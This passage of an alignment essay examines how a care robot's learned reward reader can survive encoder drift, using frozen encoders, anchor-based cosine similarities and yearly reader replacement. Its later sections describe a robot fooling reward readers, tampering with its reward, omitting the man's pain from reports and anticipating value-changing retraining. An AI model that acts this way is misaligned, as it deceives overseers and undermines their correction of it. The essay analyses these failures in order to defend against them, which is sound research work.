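A larger difference between these systems and the robot is that a language model's answer is itself the behaviour people care about, so the reward model receives all of it. The robot's report only describes its behaviour, and can mislead without containing a false sentence. "He is resting quietly and his face is relaxed" is true of the sedated man but leaves out the sedation. The makers could make such omissions harder by asking fixed questions, such as "Is he in pain?", about every situation and plan.

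Words can also change their meaning inside the robot. When its concept of comfort splits, "comfortable" might come to depend on the latent for looking comfortable. But the robot hears people talk every day, and it has to keep learning how they use words to predict what they will say. This gives it far more corrections than the raters could. This also means a year-one reader could recognise some of the robot's later concepts. In year four, the reader could score "a caller is tricking him out of his savings" even if it had never seen a comparison about telephone fraud.

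### Freezing a separate encoder

The makers could also keep a frozen copy, F, of the year-one encoder and compute the reward as w·F(o), where o is the camera image. Prasad and colleagues did something similar with Gemma. The reward for a given image would then never change, even if it was wrong.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compared fixed and changing encoders as sources of reward. Their agents received no points from the games they played, only a curiosity reward for events they failed to predict:

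r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

Here f is the agent's prediction from the current image x and the action a, and φ(x′) is the encoding of the next image. If the encoder φ changes, the reward for the same event changes too. Burda and colleagues therefore wanted encodings that were stable over time, compact, and sufficient (keeping all the important information). None of the four kinds they tried was certain to meet all three conditions.

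| Encoding | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Results on Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor |
| A random network, never trained | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random play in 70% of games |
| A network learning to infer the agent's actions | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random play in 75% of games |
| A network learning to compress images | No | Yes | Yes | No better than the two above, and somewhat unstable |

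The network that learned to infer actions beat the random network in 55% of the 48 Atari games, or about 26 games to 22, a margin that chance could easily produce. In a maze where the only points were at the exit, agents that learned from points alone never found it. Agents that also had either kind of curiosity usually learned to reach it every time.

The difference showed up when agents trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. moved to new levels. Both the fixed and the learned encoding helped on a level with similar colours, but only the learned one helped on a level set at night instead of during the day. Burda and colleagues caution that this needs testing in many more environments, but it is a small example of how a fixed encoder can become obsolete. The encoder still gave the same output for any given image, but that output was less useful for the images the agent now saw.

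As a later compromise, *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) uses an encoder that learns to compress images and then stays fixed. Burda and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can collect training images for such an encoder only from places it can already reach. Similarly, an encoder trained during the household robot's first year would reflect the house as it was before the walking frame and the downstairs bedroom. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) notes that learned encodings are unstable early in training but gradually stabilize. This may be enough for a game with a fixed set of levels, but the robot will keep encountering new things.

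Curiosity is also an easy test, because an encoder that confuses two kinds of surprise can still lead an agent to explore. To look after the man, the agent needs an encoder that can distinguish resting from lying injured.

The robot could score plans without generating images if its world model learned to predict F's output directly, as f does for φ in Burda and colleagues' formula. Each new camera image would give the correct value of F(o), so this prediction could keep up with drift in the same way as the decoder. F's output is also much smaller than an image, and the world model would not have to predict every pixel of the wallpaper.

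### Comparing situations with stored examples

The fourth interface uses the robot's own changing latents but ignores their coordinates. Suppose the makers choose some recordings from the anchor set. Whenever the robot meets a new situation, they run the new recording and the anchors through the same current encoder. The reader receives only the similarities between the new latents and those of each anchor. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two sets of latents:

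cos(z, a) = (z·a) / (‖z‖ ‖a‖).

The comfortable, smiling man from year one has latents (1, 1), and the anchor is the slightly comfortable, unsmiling man, with latents (0.4, 0). Their dot product is 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0 = 0.4, and their lengths are 1.41 and 0.4, so the cosine is 0.4/0.57, or 0.71. After the 30-degree rotation, the latents are (0.37, 1.37) and (0.35, 0.20). The dot product and lengths are unchanged, so the cosine is still 0.71. Any rotation Q preserves the cosine between latents z and an anchor a, because (Qz)·(Qa) = z·a. A reward head that reads a list of such cosines therefore needs no alignment map after a rotation.

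Other changes affect the cosine. If learning added 1 to the comfort latent in both situations, their latents would become (2, 1) and (1.4, 0), and the cosine would rise to 0.89. Moschella and colleagues note that many networks centre their latents, which removes such shifts. Stretching one latent more than another also changes the cosine. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the cosine with a product of whitened latents. Whitening rescales latents so that they vary equally in every direction, and the resulting product is unaffected by any stretch or rotation that can be undone.

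A more serious fault of the cosine, for a reward, is that it ignores length, so (0.4, 0) and (2, 0) have the same cosine with every anchor. The reader would give the same score to a man who was slightly comfortable and one who was five times as comfortable. Whitened products and ordinary distances between latents both keep this difference.

Moschella and colleagues tested their method on two sets of word encodings trained separately on different texts. They compared about 20,000 words, using 300 random words as anchors. In the original coordinates, the two encodings of a word had an average cosine of 0.01, so they were unrelated. When the researchers described each word by its similarities to the anchors, the average rose to 0.86. For most words, the closest match in the other set was the same word, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped only partly, with a score of 0.34 to 0.39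 out of 1. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that the method can also connect parts of separately trained networks, including networks trained in different languages if they have matching anchors. The robot's makers can get exactly matching anchors by running the same recordings through every version of the encoder.

None of this solves the problem of a concept splitting. When comfort splits, the new latents are (looks comfortable, is comfortable). The two are equal in every year-one recording, so a comfortable man is (1, 1) and every anchor lies on the same diagonal line. The sedated man is (1, 0), and the man whose disease has stiffened his face is (0, 1). Both have a cosine of 0.71 with the anchor (1, 1), and every other anchor is also equally similar to both men. No weights on these similarities could make the reader score one man higher than the other.

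The tie also depends on scale, as the score from a retrained head did. Doubling the numbers for "looks comfortable" would raise the sedated man's cosine with the comfortable man to 0.89 and lower the stiff-faced man's to 0.45. To separate the two cases properly, the makers would have to add a recording of a sedated man as an anchor and ask raters about it.

The similarities could still give an early warning. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify items in a graph, and compared each one's similarities with those of a network that already did the task well. This comparison needed no labels. As a network trained, its accuracy closely tracked its resemblance to the reference network, with an average correlation of 0.955 after excluding the weakest networks. The robot's makers could watch for changes in the similarities among their anchors, which a rotation alone would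 not cause. They would still need raters to judge whether a change was harmful, because it might only mean the robot had learned that a tremor in the old recordings was an early sign of disease.

### When the robot outgrows the reader

A reader that never changes will eventually become outdated, and the simplest solution is to replace it on a schedule. For example, once a year the makers could freeze a copy of the robot's current encoder, train a new reward head on it with all the stored comparisons and some new ones, and run the old and new readers side by side for a month. Raters would judge the cases on which the two readers disagreed most before the new one took over. The reward would have no coordinate drift between replacements.

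The drawback is that a yearly replacement leaves each new concept out of the reward for six months on average, if new concepts appear at random times. Telephone fraud could empty the man's bank account in that time, so the makers might use a text reader for new dangers and a frozen encoder for familiar ones. A robot that wanted to keep its current values would also know when the next replacement was due.

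A more capable robot might also learn to fool the reader. In a second experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, a conventional agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena, and the agent did little except push the blocks apart. The ReQueST agents mostly left them alone, because people had marked contact with the blocks as unsafe. The researchers warn that this worked only because people could recognise the tampering, and that future AI systems may find ways to tamper that people can't recognise.

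Several readers are harder to fool than one, especially if their mistakes are unrelated. If one plan in 1,000 would fool a given reader and the robot searches 10,000 plans, about ten will fool that reader. Suppose a second reader makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, and each plan gets the lower of its two scores. The chance that any plan fools both is then only about 1%. But if half the plans that fool the first reader also fool the second, about five will fool both, and the robot will almost certainly find at least one.

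So the readers have to make different mistakes. An image reader and a frozen encoder trained on the same raters' judgments would probably both give another dose of sedative a high score, because the raters judged by the man's face. A text reader trained on the judgments of nurses who knew about his hip might not. Using the lower score also lets one reader's false alarm block a good plan, so the makers would have to investigate disagreements instead of just accepting the lower score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking such disagreements, along with answers that get unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. It also advises testing a trained model with something other than its own reward model. For the robot, that would mean keeping at least one reader out of its training.

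The last problem is that the robot's report to its makers may not match what it represents. Its latents may contain the man's pain while the report omits it. If the reward depends on the report, the robot gets more reward by leaving out the pain, and Byrnes's argument about rewarding only visible behaviour applies.

The best reply is to train the report and the images only for accuracy, and never to let the reward change the decoder or the part of the robot that writes the report. The robot would then gain nothing from learning to describe things falsely. It could still favour plans that its reports happened to describe too favourably, just as planning can exploit any other error. The makers could check reports against what happened later, but that would be too late if a plan had done irreversible harm.

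They could also compare each report with a probe's reading of the latents. If the report said the man was comfortable and a probe for pain gave a high reading, they would know something was wrong before the robot acted. But the latents drift, so they couldn't tell whether to believe the report or the probe without checking on him.
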